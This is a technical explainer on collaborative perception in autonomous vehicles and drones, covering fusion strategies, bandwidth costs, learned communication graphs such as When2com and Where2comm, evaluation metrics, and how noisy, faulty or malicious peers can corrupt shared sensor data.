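# Collaborative perception and learned communication graphs in autonomous systems: gains and failure modes

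## Why autonomous agents share what they see

Collaborative perception is the exchange of sensor information among several agents, such as cars, drones or roadside units, so that each perceives more than it could alone. It is also called cooperative or collective perception. Most of the research concerns road vehicles, which exchange the information by radio with each other (vehicle-to-vehicle, or V2V) or with roadside equipment (vehicle-to-infrastructure, or V2I). V2X covers communication between a vehicle and anything else. The main reason for sharing is occlusion, when one object blocks the view of another. Neither a camera nor a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, can see through a bus. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, note that blocked views also cut the time a vehicle has to anticipate what others will do.

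That time can be very short. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At a steady 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car needs roughly half a metre to stop from 6 mph. At 17 mph, it covers that distance in about 0.07 seconds. By this rough estimate, which ignores the child's own movement, the car would have stopped in time if it had braked a tenth of a second earlier.

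Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from an approaching car, but an oncoming car can see the pedestrian clearly. The approaching car is the ego agent, the one whose perception we are discussing and which receives messages. The oncoming car is a peer, which is any other agent that sends messages to the ego agent. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) used a very similar scene, in which a child chases a ball out from behind a parked car, to motivate an early system for merging messages.

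### From the peer's sensor to the ego agent's boxes

The peer's LiDAR records a sweep, one full turn of the scanner, as a point cloud, which is a list of the places where laser pulses hit something. An encoder, the earlier part of a neural network, turns the points into a feature map, a grid of numbers that summarises what the sensor recorded at each place. In driving systems the grid is usually a bird's-eye view, where each cell stands for a patch of ground seen from above. A cell may hold 64 numbers. Their meaning comes from training, and a person cannot tell directly from them that a cell contains a pedestrian. The peer compresses the map and sends it with its own position and heading and the time of the recording.

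All the positions in that message are relative to the peer, so they have to be converted to the ego agent's coordinates. *From Features to Reference Points* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) uses the standard formula for a single point, q = Rp + t, where p is the point in the peer's coordinates, q is the same point in the ego agent's, R is the rotation between the two headings and t is the displacement between the two vehicles. Suppose the oncoming car is 40 metres ahead of the ego car and 3.5 metres to its left, facing it. It detects a pedestrian 12 metres ahead of itself and 6 metres to its own left. Rotating those coordinates by 180 degrees and adding the displacement puts the pedestrian 28 metres ahead of the ego car and 2.5 metres to its right, where the van blocks the view. A feature map needs the same conversion for every cell, with some interpolation because the two grids rarely line up. In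 some systems the peers convert the data beforehand. In *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang et al., 2021), each neighbour moved its points into the ego vehicle's frame before computing features.

Fusion combines the converted map with the ego agent's own map. A decoder, the later part of the network, then turns the result into a list of boxes, each with a centre, length, width, height, heading and confidence score. The driving software plans around these boxes. An error at any earlier step, including one made inside another vehicle, can misplace a box or leave it out.

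### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Agents can exchange information at other points along this chain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, have a compact notation for the choice. Write f for everything an agent does to its data before sending, and g for everything the receiver does afterwards. With ego data E and peer data P₁ to Pₙ, the result is

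y = g(f(E), f(P₁), …, f(Pₙ)).

In early fusion, peers do almost no processing. They send raw sensor data, and the ego agent runs one network on the combined data. In intermediate fusion, each peer runs an encoder and sends the resulting feature map. In late fusion, each peer runs a complete detector and sends bounding boxes, so the ego agent only has to match and merge the lists.

Early fusion, in which cars share raw sensor data, loses the least information. If two cars each get a few laser returns from a distant cyclist, neither may have enough to detect the cyclist alone, but their pooled points might be enough. Hu, Fang and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (2026) that late fusion, which merges boxes, cannot recover an object that every local detector missed. They treat raw sharing mainly as a near-upper bound for comparison, because of its demands on the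 radio link and on synchronisation. The receiver must also process every sender's sensor data, which Wang and colleagues thought might prevent it from keeping up in real time.

The case for late fusion is mostly practical. Any vehicle can interpret a bounding box, but a feature map is usable only by a network trained to read it, so two manufacturers with different encoders cannot simply swap maps. Zhu and colleagues therefore exchange only object positions, velocities and sizes. Their ego vehicle pairs each received object with its own nearest detection if the two lie within a set distance, and adds unpaired objects in its perception range as new candidates. The pedestrian behind the van will always be unpaired because the ego vehicle has no detection of its own to match. The ego vehicle therefore cannot use its own sensors to confirm the report that is most useful to it.

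### What each message costs to send

A simple calculation shows how much data each option sends. The simulated LiDAR in OPV2V produces 1.3 million points per second, or 130,000 per sweep at ten sweeps a second, and each point needs four numbers (three coordinates and the strength of the reflection). The feature map uses the grid of 128 by 256 cells, with 64 numbers each, from *LR-V2X* (2026), a system designed for lossy, low-bandwidth links. The late fusion estimate assumes 50 boxes of eight numbers each, seven for geometry and one for confidence. All the estimates use 32-bit numbers and leave out compression and packet overhead. The last column assumes a link of 25 megabits per second, the rate Wang and colleagues used for vehicle radio at 120 metres.

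| Message | Size of one | Rate at ten per second | Time to send one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR sweep | 2.1 MB | 166 Mbit/s | 0.67 s |
| Feature map | 8.4 MB | 671 Mbit/s | 2.7 s |
| 50 boxes | 1.6 kB | 0.13 Mbit/s | 0.0005 s |

A new sweep arrives every 0.1 seconds, so such a link is too slow for either the raw points or the uncompressed map, even with a single sender. Other radios do not help much. *V2X-DSC* (2026), which works with a map twice as large, gives the bandwidth as about 10 megabits per second for the older DSRC vehicle radio and 50 to 100 for its cellular alternative, shared among all the neighbours.

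In this example, the feature map is four times larger than the sweep it summarises because the grid stores 64 numbers for every cell, including those that cover empty road. Intermediate fusion therefore needs compression to use less bandwidth than sharing the raw sweep, although papers usually present it as a bandwidth-saving compromise between early and late fusion. With cameras, the features can be smaller than the raw data, as in *BEVCooper* (2025), which has 2.46 MB of images per frame and 512 kB of features.

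Feature maps have the advantage of compressing well. Wang and colleagues shrank theirs 417-fold, against 33-fold for LiDAR points, with little loss of accuracy, and estimated a sending time of about 9 milliseconds. Among more recent systems, *LR-V2X* cuts the 8.4 MB map to a 128 kB message. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) replaces features with six-bit indices into a shared codebook of 64 entries, and operates at 2.0 kB per peer on a dataset of real roadside and vehicle recordings. At ten messages a second that is 0.16 megabits per second, close to the bandwidth needed for the 50 boxes. Bandwidth is therefore a weaker argument for late fusion than it was in 2020, although sharing features still has the problem of incompatible networks.

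### Who sends to whom

The total load also depends on the number of senders. In a communication graph, agents are nodes and messages are directed edges from sender to receiver. An edge can have a weight that represents how much the receiver relies on that message. In a fixed graph, a rule determines the edges, typically that every agent broadcasts to all others within radio range. If N agents are all within range of each other, they have N(N − 1) links, which is 20 for five agents and 2,450 for fifty.

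A radio broadcast reaches many receivers at once, so the number of transmissions grows only linearly with N. But each receiver still has to decode and fuse N − 1 messages, and all the transmissions must share one channel. Fifty cars each sending 128 kB ten times a second would need more than 500 megabits per second in total, several times what V2X-DSC allows for a whole neighbourhood.

In a learned graph, a network chooses the edges from what the agents currently see. In *When2com*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2020) trained agents to score how useful their peers were likely to be and to drop links with low scores. This can greatly reduce communication, but the network can also choose the wrong peer.

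### How researchers score the result

The basic measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where a predicted and a true box overlap divided by the total area they cover. For a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, a predicted box of the right size that sits half a metre too far forward overlaps the true one by 9 square metres out of a combined 11, an IoU of 0.82. If the box is half a metre too far to the side instead, the overlap is 7.5 out of 12.5, an IoU of 0.60. Researchers count a box as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7, so the box with the sideways error would be correct at 0.5 but not at 0.7.

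Average precision (AP) extends this to a whole set of detections. Suppose a scene holds four cars and the detector returns one box for each, with IoUs of 0.90, 0.82, 0.60 and 0.75, listed from most to least confident. At a threshold of 0.5, all four boxes are correct and AP is 1. At 0.7, the third box counts as a false alarm and its car as missed. Precision, the share of boxes so far down the list that are correct, is 1 when the detector finds its first and second cars and 0.75 when it finds its third, with the fourth box. Each car is a quarter of the total and the missed car contributes 0, so AP@0.7 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Real detectors also score lower at the stricter threshold. One that Xu and colleagues tested without any collaboration had an AP of 0.635 at 0.5 and 0.406 at 0.7.

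Some systems label every cell of a map instead of drawing boxes. They are usually scored by mean IoU, which is the IoU of each class of cell averaged over the classes. Suppose vehicles occupy 10 cells of a 100-cell map, and the network marks 10 cells as vehicle and gets 8 of them right. The IoU is 8/12, or 0.67, for the vehicle class and 88/92, or 0.96, for the background. The high background score raises the mean to 0.81, even though the network missed a fifth of the vehicle cells.

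Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because they cover different objects. Xu and colleagues scored only vehicles that at least one connected car's LiDAR had hit, while Wang and colleagues also included objects that no LiDAR had hit. The OPV2V boxes cover only vehicles, so a high AP on that dataset is at best indirect evidence that a system can detect pedestrians behind vans.

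### What a signature proves, and three kinds of bad message

V2X standards already protect against forged messages, usually with digital signatures. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, which a certificate ties to an enrolled participant. If anyone changes a single bit on the way, or signs with a different key, the check fails. A successful check therefore establishes that the holder of that key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It does not establish that the message is true, for example that there really is a pedestrian behind a van.

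Zhang and colleagues design their attacks to exploit this gap. They assume an attacker who physically controls one participating vehicle and cannot break the cryptography, but can change the data before the vehicle puts it in the protected message. Running the perception software in secure hardware could in principle close part of the gap, but they consider such hardware difficult to deploy and itself vulnerable to attack.

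False content can also reach the ego agent without an attacker. A noisy message from a peer reports a real object, but with imprecise measurements. *A Cooperative Perception System Robust to Localization Errors* (Song, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian hidden by a bus. The helping car detects the pedestrian but has its own position slightly wrong, so the ego car places the pedestrian in the wrong spot and may still hit them.

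A faulty message comes from a peer whose sensor, software or neural network has failed. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort detection errors into missed objects, misplaced objects and detections of objects that don't exist. A peer can pass on any of these errors unintentionally. The researchers add that correct information can also lead to a wrong result if the ego agent fuses it badly.

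A malicious message is one that an accepted participant falsifies on purpose. In the notation above, the attacker sends f(P) + δ instead of f(P), where δ is a perturbation, a small change computed to make the receiver's network err. With late fusion, the attacker can just add a false box to the list, without computing a perturbation. Unlike noise, an attacker can choose errors for their consequences, such as placing a false obstacle where it would cause hard braking or erasing a pedestrian the vehicle needs to avoid. The attacker can also keep the forged data within the limits of what a real sensor would produce.

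If a peer reports a pedestrian two metres from the true position, the cause could be a poor satellite fix, a badly calibrated LiDAR or a deliberate lie. The message can carry a valid signature in all three cases, so a single message may not be enough to tell them apart. The right response depends on the cause. A receiver can correct for a position error once it has estimated it, but it should discount a faulty sensor until someone repairs it and stop relying on a malicious peer altogether.

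## Learning whom to ask and when

The radio link cannot carry a full feature map from every peer in range, so the ego agent has to choose which peers to ask. Networks that learn to make this choice grew out of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

### From open broadcast to a handshake

Two systems from 2016 let agents learn their own messages. In CommNet, every agent broadcasts the internal state of its network to a shared channel, and the others act on the average of what they receive. In DIAL, each agent has a recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next and estimates how good each action is from the agent's own observation and the others' messages. TarMAC (2019) added targeting, in which the sender and receiver together determine how much a message counts.

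In the When2com paper, Liu and colleagues point out that most of this work took place in simple two-dimensional grid worlds, where there is little to perceive. The agents also still broadcast to everyone, so targeting changed how much a receiver relied on each message but saved no bandwidth.

*Who2com* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) replaced the broadcast with a handshake borrowed from computer networking. A drone with a damaged camera image sends out a short request. Each of the other drones compares the request with its own view and returns a single number, the matching score. The first drone then connects to the highest scorer and receives its full feature map, so only one large message is sent regardless of the number of drones.

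The researchers tested this with five simulated drones on semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, building, grass and so on. In the simplest test, one of the four peers held an undamaged copy of the view that the first drone had lost. The handshake reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% without help. Sending all four feature maps and joining them used four times the data and reached only 72.6%. The request was essential in this test. When the researchers replaced it with a constant, the drone picked the right peer 25.5% of the time, about what chance would give with four candidates.

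When the peers' views only partly overlapped with the lost one, the request raised accuracy much less, from 78.1% to 80.4%. The peers had already shifted their images to the first drone's viewpoint, so the amount of missing image in each shifted view may have been enough to indicate which peer could help. A network that received all four maps and weighted them reached 84.4%.

Who2com connects an agent to one peer every time, even when the agent's own view is fine and every available peer has a worse one. When2com also lets the agent choose not to ask any peer.

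### How When2com builds its graph

Each agent i turns its image into two lists of numbers, a query qᵢ and a key kᵢ. The query summarises what the agent might need, and the key summarises what it could offer. The agent broadcasts the query but keeps the key to itself, so only the query has to be short. In a test on recognising objects, making queries longer than about 16 numbers did not help agents choose the right peer, but longer keys kept helping up to 1,024 numbers. At 32 bits per number, a 16-number query takes up 64 bytes, compared with about half a megabyte for a feature map in the drone tests.

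When a query arrives, agent j compares it with its own key:

mᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ W kⱼ / √K.

K is the length of the key. W is a matrix of learned weights with one row for each number in the query and one column for each number in the key, so the query and key can have different lengths. Dividing by √K keeps the scores from growing just because the key is long. Agent i also matches its query against its own key, which gives a self-score mᵢᵢ. A high self-score means the agent probably already has what it needs.

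The scores for agent i form one row of a table. A softmax turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(mᵢₖ).

With N agents, When2com then sets every weight below 1/N to zero. The remaining weights are the edges of the communication graph. The peers on those edges send their feature maps to agent i, which computes their weighted sum. The decoder receives this sum alongside agent i's own map.

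Take three agents, so that the threshold is 1/3, and look at agent 1 at two different moments.

| Agent 1's view | Scores for agents 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Weights above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.18, 0.66, 0.16 | Agent 2 |
| Clear | 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | Agent 1 itself |

When agent 1's view is damaged, it requests agent 2's feature map and adds it with a weight of 0.66. If the view is clear, the only weight left is agent 1's own, so no feature map is sent over the radio link. Agent 1 still sends its short query every time, because its peers need it to compute their scores.

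The weights in a row add up to 1, so the largest is always at least 1/N and at least one entry survives. The weights also depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from all three scores in the damaged row would leave the weights unchanged, and agent 1 would still ask agent 2. An agent may therefore still request a map from the least bad peer even if every camera is in fog.

### Training the links without labels for them

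The only training labels are the correct segmentations, so nobody has to label which agents should have communicated. During training, one computer has access to all the agents' images. It adds up all the feature maps using the full row of weights, without removing the small ones, and measures how far the resulting segmentation is from the correct one. Backpropagation then computes how each number in the network contributed to this error, the loss L.

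For a single score, the calculation comes to

∂L/∂mᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ g · (fⱼ − f̄ᵢ).

Here fⱼ is peer j's feature map, f̄ᵢ is the current weighted sum, and g is the direction in which changing that sum would increase the loss fastest. If moving the sum towards peer j's features would reduce the loss, the derivative is negative, and training adjusts the queries, keys and W to raise the score. If it would increase the loss, training lowers the score. Over many examples, the scores come to reflect which peers improve the segmentation.

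Because of the factor aᵢⱼ at the front, a peer whose weight is already close to zero produces almost no correction. If that peer is useful, training may be slow to raise its weight.

The decoder also receives different inputs in training and in use. In the damaged example, it trains on 0.18f₁ + 0.66f₂ + 0.16f₃ but later receives only 0.66f₂. Training skips the cut because a hard threshold provides little gradient for backpropagation, since a small change in a score usually leaves the same links in place. Who2com has a similar mismatch, as it trains on a weighted sum of all peers and then uses only the best one. Liu and colleagues found that this simple approach worked about as well as more complex alternatives.

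The loss also determines what counts as useful. In both drone systems, it rewards better segmentation, whether or not that would change what the drone does next. *Be My Eye* (2026) instead trains the messages between robots on the receiving robot's actions, so the sender's network learns to send the information its partner needs to act.

### Why the advantage shrank when views only partly overlapped

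The main When2com tests used five to six simulated drones in a city, with several cameras damaged at once. In one test, every drone with a damaged image had a peer with a clean copy of that image. In the other, peers saw only parts of the same scene. The table gives mean IoU in percent, averaged over damaged and undamaged views, and the data sent per frame.

| Method | Clean copy: mean IoU | Data | Partial overlap: mean IoU | Data |
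|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 43.19 | 0 | 35.97 | 0 |
| CommNet | 38.18 | 2.5 MB | 37.82 | 2.0 MB |
| Who2com | 44.04 | 0.5 MB | 38.84 | 0.5 MB |
| TarMAC | 53.92 | 2.5 MB | 40.59 | 2.0 MB |
| When2com | 57.28 | 0.385 MB | 40.82 | 0.55 MB |
| No damage, no communication | 57.80 | 0 | 48.14 | 0 |

CommNet did worse than no communication in the clean-copy test because it averages all the views, including the damaged ones. Who2com barely helped, partly because it makes every drone take in another drone's image, even when its own is good. When2com used an average of 0.77 links per drone. In a related test where a single drone needed help in half of its frames, When2com sent 0.98 MB per frame, compared with 2 MB for Who2com. That is close to the half one would expect to save if the link opened only when the drone needed it.

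The last row of the table shows the drones' score with undamaged cameras. In the clean-copy test, When2com recovered 96% of the difference between that score and the score without communication, and TarMAC recovered 73%. With partial overlap, they recovered 40% and 38%. When2com's lead over TarMAC shrank from 3.36 points to 0.23, too small to rank the two methods without repeated training runs.

The likely reason is that in one test a single peer has an exact copy of the lost image, while in the other the views only partly overlap. When an exact copy exists, finding the peer that has it is nearly the whole task, and mixing in anything from the others does harm, so a method that picks one peer and drops the rest has a large advantage. When views only partly overlap, even the best peer leaves much of the scene missing, and a peer that TarMAC keeps at a low weight may contribute something useful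 that When2com cuts off.

Road traffic is closer to the second test, since no other car has a copy of the ego car's camera image. When2com's more relevant result for driving is therefore that it matched TarMAC with about a quarter of the bandwidth.

### A high score does not mean an honest peer

A When2com score predicts how much a peer's features will help with the task. It is based on a short query and a key, before the receiver has seen any of the peer's feature map. It does not measure whether the peer is honest. The experiments included damaged cameras but no dishonest agents, so what follows is inferred from the design.

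The supporting agent keeps its key, so it also computes the match score, and the receiver has to trust the result. Suppose a fourth agent joins the example with the damaged view and reports a score of 5. The weights become 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, and the threshold is now 1/4, so the receiver loses its link to agent 2, which could have helped. Even with a clear view, where the scores are 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 5, the newcomer gets a weight of 0.94, and the receiver requests the newcomer's feature map despite needing no help.

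Peers could send their keys so that the receiver calculates the score itself. A key of 1,024 numbers would add only 4 kB per peer, but a malicious peer could falsify the key as easily as the score.

Unintentional faults are a milder problem, at least if they resemble the training data. Training included peers with noisy images, so the networks could learn to give such views low scores. If a peer has a sharp image but a badly calibrated position, the image shows no comparable sign of the fault.

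### Scheduling among many peers

A group of five or six drones offers few partners to choose from, and the standard driving datasets have even fewer agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *WHALES*, a simulated traffic dataset with an average of 8.4 cooperating agents per scene, to study how an agent should choose among its peers. Their scheduler uses a fixed rule. The ego car broadcasts its position, and each peer replies with how many of the objects it detected a moment ago lie within the ego car's range. The ego car then picks the peer with the highest count.

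With one helper and a detection range of 50 metres, this rule reached a mean AP of 62.7 across vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Choosing the nearest peer gave 58.3, no better than the 58.4 from choosing one at random. In a differently trained model, mean AP rose from 59.9 with one helper to 66.1 with four, then stayed around 65 with five or more. The rule still relies on what peers report about themselves. It also has a weakness that When2com lacks, because a faulty detector that reports nonexistent objects will raise its own count and so look more useful.

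*BEVCooper*, the camera-based system from the previous section, chooses peers by their track record. After each round, *BEVCooper* gives every selected peer i a reward:

gᵢ = (1 − IoU(map with i, map without i)) + ωAᵢ.

The first part of the reward measures how much the finished map changes when the ego car leaves out that peer's features. Aᵢ is the share of the peer's field of view that lies outside the ego car's own, and ω is its weight. In the earlier example, the oncoming car is 40 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. If each car has a field of view of 100 by 100 metres centred on itself, the two fields share an area of 60 by 96.5 metres, so Aᵢ is 0.42. If the maps with and without the peer have an IoU of 0.9 and ω is 1, the reward is 0.52. Computing the reward requires running the last stage of the network once more for each peer, which takes 2 to 4 milliseconds each time.

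The ego car alternates between trying out all the peers and using those with the best average so far, in phases that double in length over time. If each peer's usefulness follows a stable random pattern, the shortfall against always choosing the peers that are best on average grows only with the logarithm of time. Traffic may not stay stable for long enough. The seventh phase of using the best peers lasts 64 rounds, or 6.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 90 metres. Restarting the count when cars join or leave the group can limit the problem.

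Because the ego car computes this reward itself, a peer can no longer earn it just by claiming to be useful. But the first part of the reward is calculated without a correct map, so it measures how much a peer changes the map, not whether the changes are accurate. A peer that fills the map with nonexistent objects could therefore earn a high reward. This, too, is an inference from the formula, not a test result.

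The WHALES scheduler and BEVCooper both work within a communication limit, so *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2026) is too sweeping in saying that earlier research does not explicitly address the choice of helpers under limited communication resources. It is fairer to say that most of these methods are designed to produce a better map or a higher AP, with little attention to whether the driver needs the information.

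*SRA-CP*, by a separate team (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), makes that need the trigger for communicating. The team cites its own earlier work, in which only 0.1% of driving scenarios required cooperation. Cars normally broadcast only their position, their speed and a compact map of what they can see. Each car traces lines of sight on its map to find blind zones and estimates how dangerous each one is. It requests features only if the risk exceeds a threshold, and only from a peer whose coverage includes the blind zone.

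They tested the system on OPV2V, the simulated dataset from the previous section, with a fifth of the data that full sharing would need. For the riskiest objects, AP@0.7 was 0.470, the same as with full sharing. Where2comm, which sends the regions where the sender is most confident, reached 0.418. The system's improvement over Where2comm, about 13%, is the largest in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 15%. The experiments compare detections at a fixed amount of data and do not measure how often the trigger would fail to open a link when a blind zone was dangerous, which is the error that matters most in a system that shares nothing by default. Hu and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation in this field still relies heavily on simulation and offline tests.

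Accepting or rejecting each peer as a whole becomes wasteful as the number of peers grows. *SV2V-RSim* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated scenes with an average of 16.2 cooperating cars. Each peer first sends its position and a small confidence map. The ego car's network compares these maps with its own features and requests from each peer only the patches the ego car lacks. This method reached an AP@0.5 of 62.6 for motor vehicles, against 55.6 for CoBEVT, which receives everything from every peer and needs about ten times the data. For pedestrians, CoBEVT scored higher, at 12.7 against 11.3, but both scores are very low.

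### When the senders decide

Wang, Waqar and colleagues (2025), in *Assemble the Puzzle*, doubt that choosing partners saves much airtime on the road. Since one broadcast serves every neighbour, removing an edge from the graph saves airtime only if no other receiver needs the same message. In their system, JigsawComm, the senders therefore decide what to send. Each agent broadcasts a short list of its most valuable map cells with a usefulness score for each. All agents apply the same ranking rule to the same lists, and for each cell only the two agents with the highest scores send their features.

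The scores again come from training without labels. The researchers run the trained detector once with every agent's map, then once for each agent with that agent's map left out. A small network learns to predict the resulting change in the detector's output from the agent's own data alone, so no agent has to repeat these runs when the system is in use.

The researchers tested the scores on cells that several agents could see, using recordings from real vehicles and roadside units. On the CooperScene dataset, AP@0.5 was 73.8 when only the agent with the highest learned score sent each such cell, compared with 74.4 when every agent sent it, which took about three times as many cells. Choosing the most confident agent gave 70.9, a random agent 65.7, and the nearest agent 63.7, in line with the WHALES result that distance is a poor guide. On a second dataset, V2X-Real, the learned score and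 plain confidence performed almost equally (63.9 and 64.1). The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets to the fact that more agents see the same vehicle in CooperScene and their views differ more in quality, so the choice of sender matters more.

Moving the decision to the senders changes the effect of a false score. In When2com, a peer that exaggerates its score misleads the agents that asked it. In JigsawComm, every honest agent reads the same list and holds back its own features for a cell if two others rank higher. One false score takes only one of the two places, so the best honest sender can still transmit. If two malicious peers both claimed the cell, they would fill both places, and no honest agent would send its features for that patch of road. JigsawComm did not test this case, but it follows from the ranking rule. The accompanying box lists could still reveal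 an object there if an honest agent had detected it on its own.

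## Choosing which parts of a scene to send

When2com sends a peer's whole feature map or nothing. Most of a map covers empty road or objects the ego agent can already see, so later systems select individual cells. Much of this work builds on *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), in which each agent ranks the cells of its map by how likely they are to contain an object and sends only the highest-ranked ones.

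### How Where2comm picks cells

An agent's detector already gives every cell a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an object. Where2comm reuses these scores as a spatial confidence map, C. The request map, R, is the opposite:

R = 1 − C.

A low score can mean that the ground is empty or that something blocks the view. The agent cannot tell which, so it requests information about every cell with a low score.

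The agents then exchange messages in rounds. In the first round, each agent broadcasts its request map and the features of the cells where its own confidence is highest. From the second round on, sender i multiplies its confidence by receiver j's request, cell by cell, and selects the largest products:

Mᵢⱼ = select(Cᵢ × Rⱼ).

M contains a 1 for each selected cell and a 0 for every other cell. The bandwidth determines how many cells the sender can select. With two rounds, the first uses about 20% of the data budget and the second uses the rest.

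Take a grid of six cells, with the oncoming car as the sender and the ego car as the receiver.

| What the cell contains | Peer's confidence | Ego's confidence | Ego's request | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian behind the van | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
| Car at the junction | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.280 |
| Distant cyclist | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
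| Empty road | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Reflection that the ego car mistakes for a car | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Suppose the peer can send one cell in the first round and two in the second. It first sends the cell containing the van, where its confidence is highest, although the ego car can already see the van. By the second round, the peer has the ego car's request map. If its own scores have not changed, it sends the cells containing the pedestrian and the car at the junction.

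The largest request in the table is for empty road. Most cells on a real map are empty, so the request will be close to 1 almost everywhere. It therefore mainly removes objects that the receiver has already found. Unlike the line-of-sight maps in SRA-CP, it does not single out blind spots.

The selected cells also determine the communication graph. In the first round, every agent sends to every other. After that, there is an edge from i to j only if Mᵢⱼ contains at least one 1. Suppose a third car also sees the car at the junction, with a confidence of 0.5 and so a product of 0.20. If both senders share the budget of two cells, the oncoming car's cells, at 0.76 and 0.28, fill it, and the third car's edge to the ego car disappears. The paper's formal version uses a shared budget like this. If each link had its own budget, every sender could still send its best cells, and no edge would disappear.

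*HydraCollab* (2026) also lets the ego agent choose which type of sensor data to request. The agent uses all the confidence maps to decide whether to ask a peer for radar features, LiDAR features or a fusion of the two.

### Accuracy against data volume in 2022

Hu and colleagues tested Where2comm on four datasets. Only one, DAIR-V2X, contains real recordings, each from one vehicle and one roadside unit. The table shows some of the results, with the paper's logarithmic data volumes converted to bytes. DiscoNet is an earlier system that sends the full map.

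| Method on DAIR-V2X | Data | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| Where2comm | 2.7 kB | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| Where2comm | 189 kB | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| Where2comm | 299 kB | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| Where2comm | 1.5 MB | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| Where2comm, all cells | 6.4 MB | 63.7 | 48.9 |
| DiscoNet | 6.4 MB | 54.3 | 44.9 |

Sending about a quarter of the data gave almost the full accuracy. With very small messages, AP@0.7 was lower than with no sharing, and it recovered only between 189 and 299 kB. AP@0.5 rose slightly over the same range. Shared cells that help the receiver find objects but shift some of its boxes would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

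The best-known result comes from camera-only tests on OPV2V. At AP@0.5, Where2comm scored 40.1 with about 51 bytes, beating the 39.8 of V2X-ViT, which shares full maps, with more than 100,000 times less data. At AP@0.7, Where2comm scored 15.4 with messages of the same size, below V2X-ViT's 16.4. It overtook V2X-ViT at 72 kB, which is still about 71 times less data.

The byte counts cover only the selected features. If the agents use more than one round, they must also send the request map. On a grid of 80 by 80 cells, the map takes 25.6 kB at 32 bits per cell, about 500 times the size of the 51-byte message. The team ran each experiment only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

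### Shared codebooks and messages fitted to the task

A selected cell with 64 numbers of 32 bits still takes up 256 bytes. Hu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Communication in Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception*, reduced this with a codebook, a list of typical feature vectors that all agents store in advance. Their system, PragComm, replaces each selected vector F with the number of the closest entry D:

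index = the l that minimises ‖F − Dₗ‖².

Suppose each feature vector has two numbers and the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the vector (0.9, 0.2), the squared distances to these entries are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45. The sender transmits 2, the index of the closest entry, and the receiver looks up (1, 0). With 256 entries, an index takes one byte, 1/256 the size of the original features. On a map of 25,000 cells, the cell's position takes about two bytes, more than its content, but the paper's data counts don't include positions.

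This communication is called "pragmatic" because a message only has to help the receiver detect and track objects, not let it reconstruct the sender's data. Codebook entries are therefore chosen in training to stay close to the original features and to lose little detection accuracy.

PragComm also omits the request map. If agent j did not send a cell in the previous exchange, its peers treat that cell as one where j needs information. This uses no bandwidth, but it also includes cells where j detected objects and lacked the bandwidth to send them.

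To save more data, PragComm sends all its selected cells only every few frames. In between, it sends only those where a tracked object is changing its motion, and the receiver extrapolates the rest at constant velocity. Under this rule, a pedestrian who comes into view between full updates has no track yet, so the receiver gets no data about them until the next full update. At ten frames per second with a full update every third frame, this delay can reach 0.2 seconds.

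With the data volume held at about 66 kB on OPV2V, skipping frames improved detection by about 2% and using the codebook improved it by about 4%. The paper's headline comparisons are less useful because its accuracy gains of 25.81%, 7.7% and 1.9% and its savings of 55 and 105 times are identical to those in the Where2comm paper, although it reports the 7.7% and the 105 for a different dataset.

*Communication-Efficient Collaborative Perception via Information Filling with Codebook* (2024) combines a codebook with a selection rule that stops several senders from describing the same area. In an example scene, the method produced better detections than earlier systems while sending 1,256 times less data.

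### Selecting points and radio symbols

A bird's-eye grid flattens the scene and loses much of its height information. *Beyond BEV* (Li, Yuan et al., 2025) replaces the grid cells with point-level tokens. Its system, CoPLOT, places sampling points at regular intervals in three dimensions and summarises the laser returns around each one as a short list of numbers. A network scores the tokens, and the agent sends the highest-scoring ones with their coordinates.

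The paper reports roughly 90% less communication with no loss of accuracy on its benchmarks. On DAIR-V2X, CoPLOT reached an AP@0.7 of 0.593, compared with 0.401 for Where2comm. Where2comm scored 0.489 in its own paper, so part of the difference may come from how each team trained and tested it.

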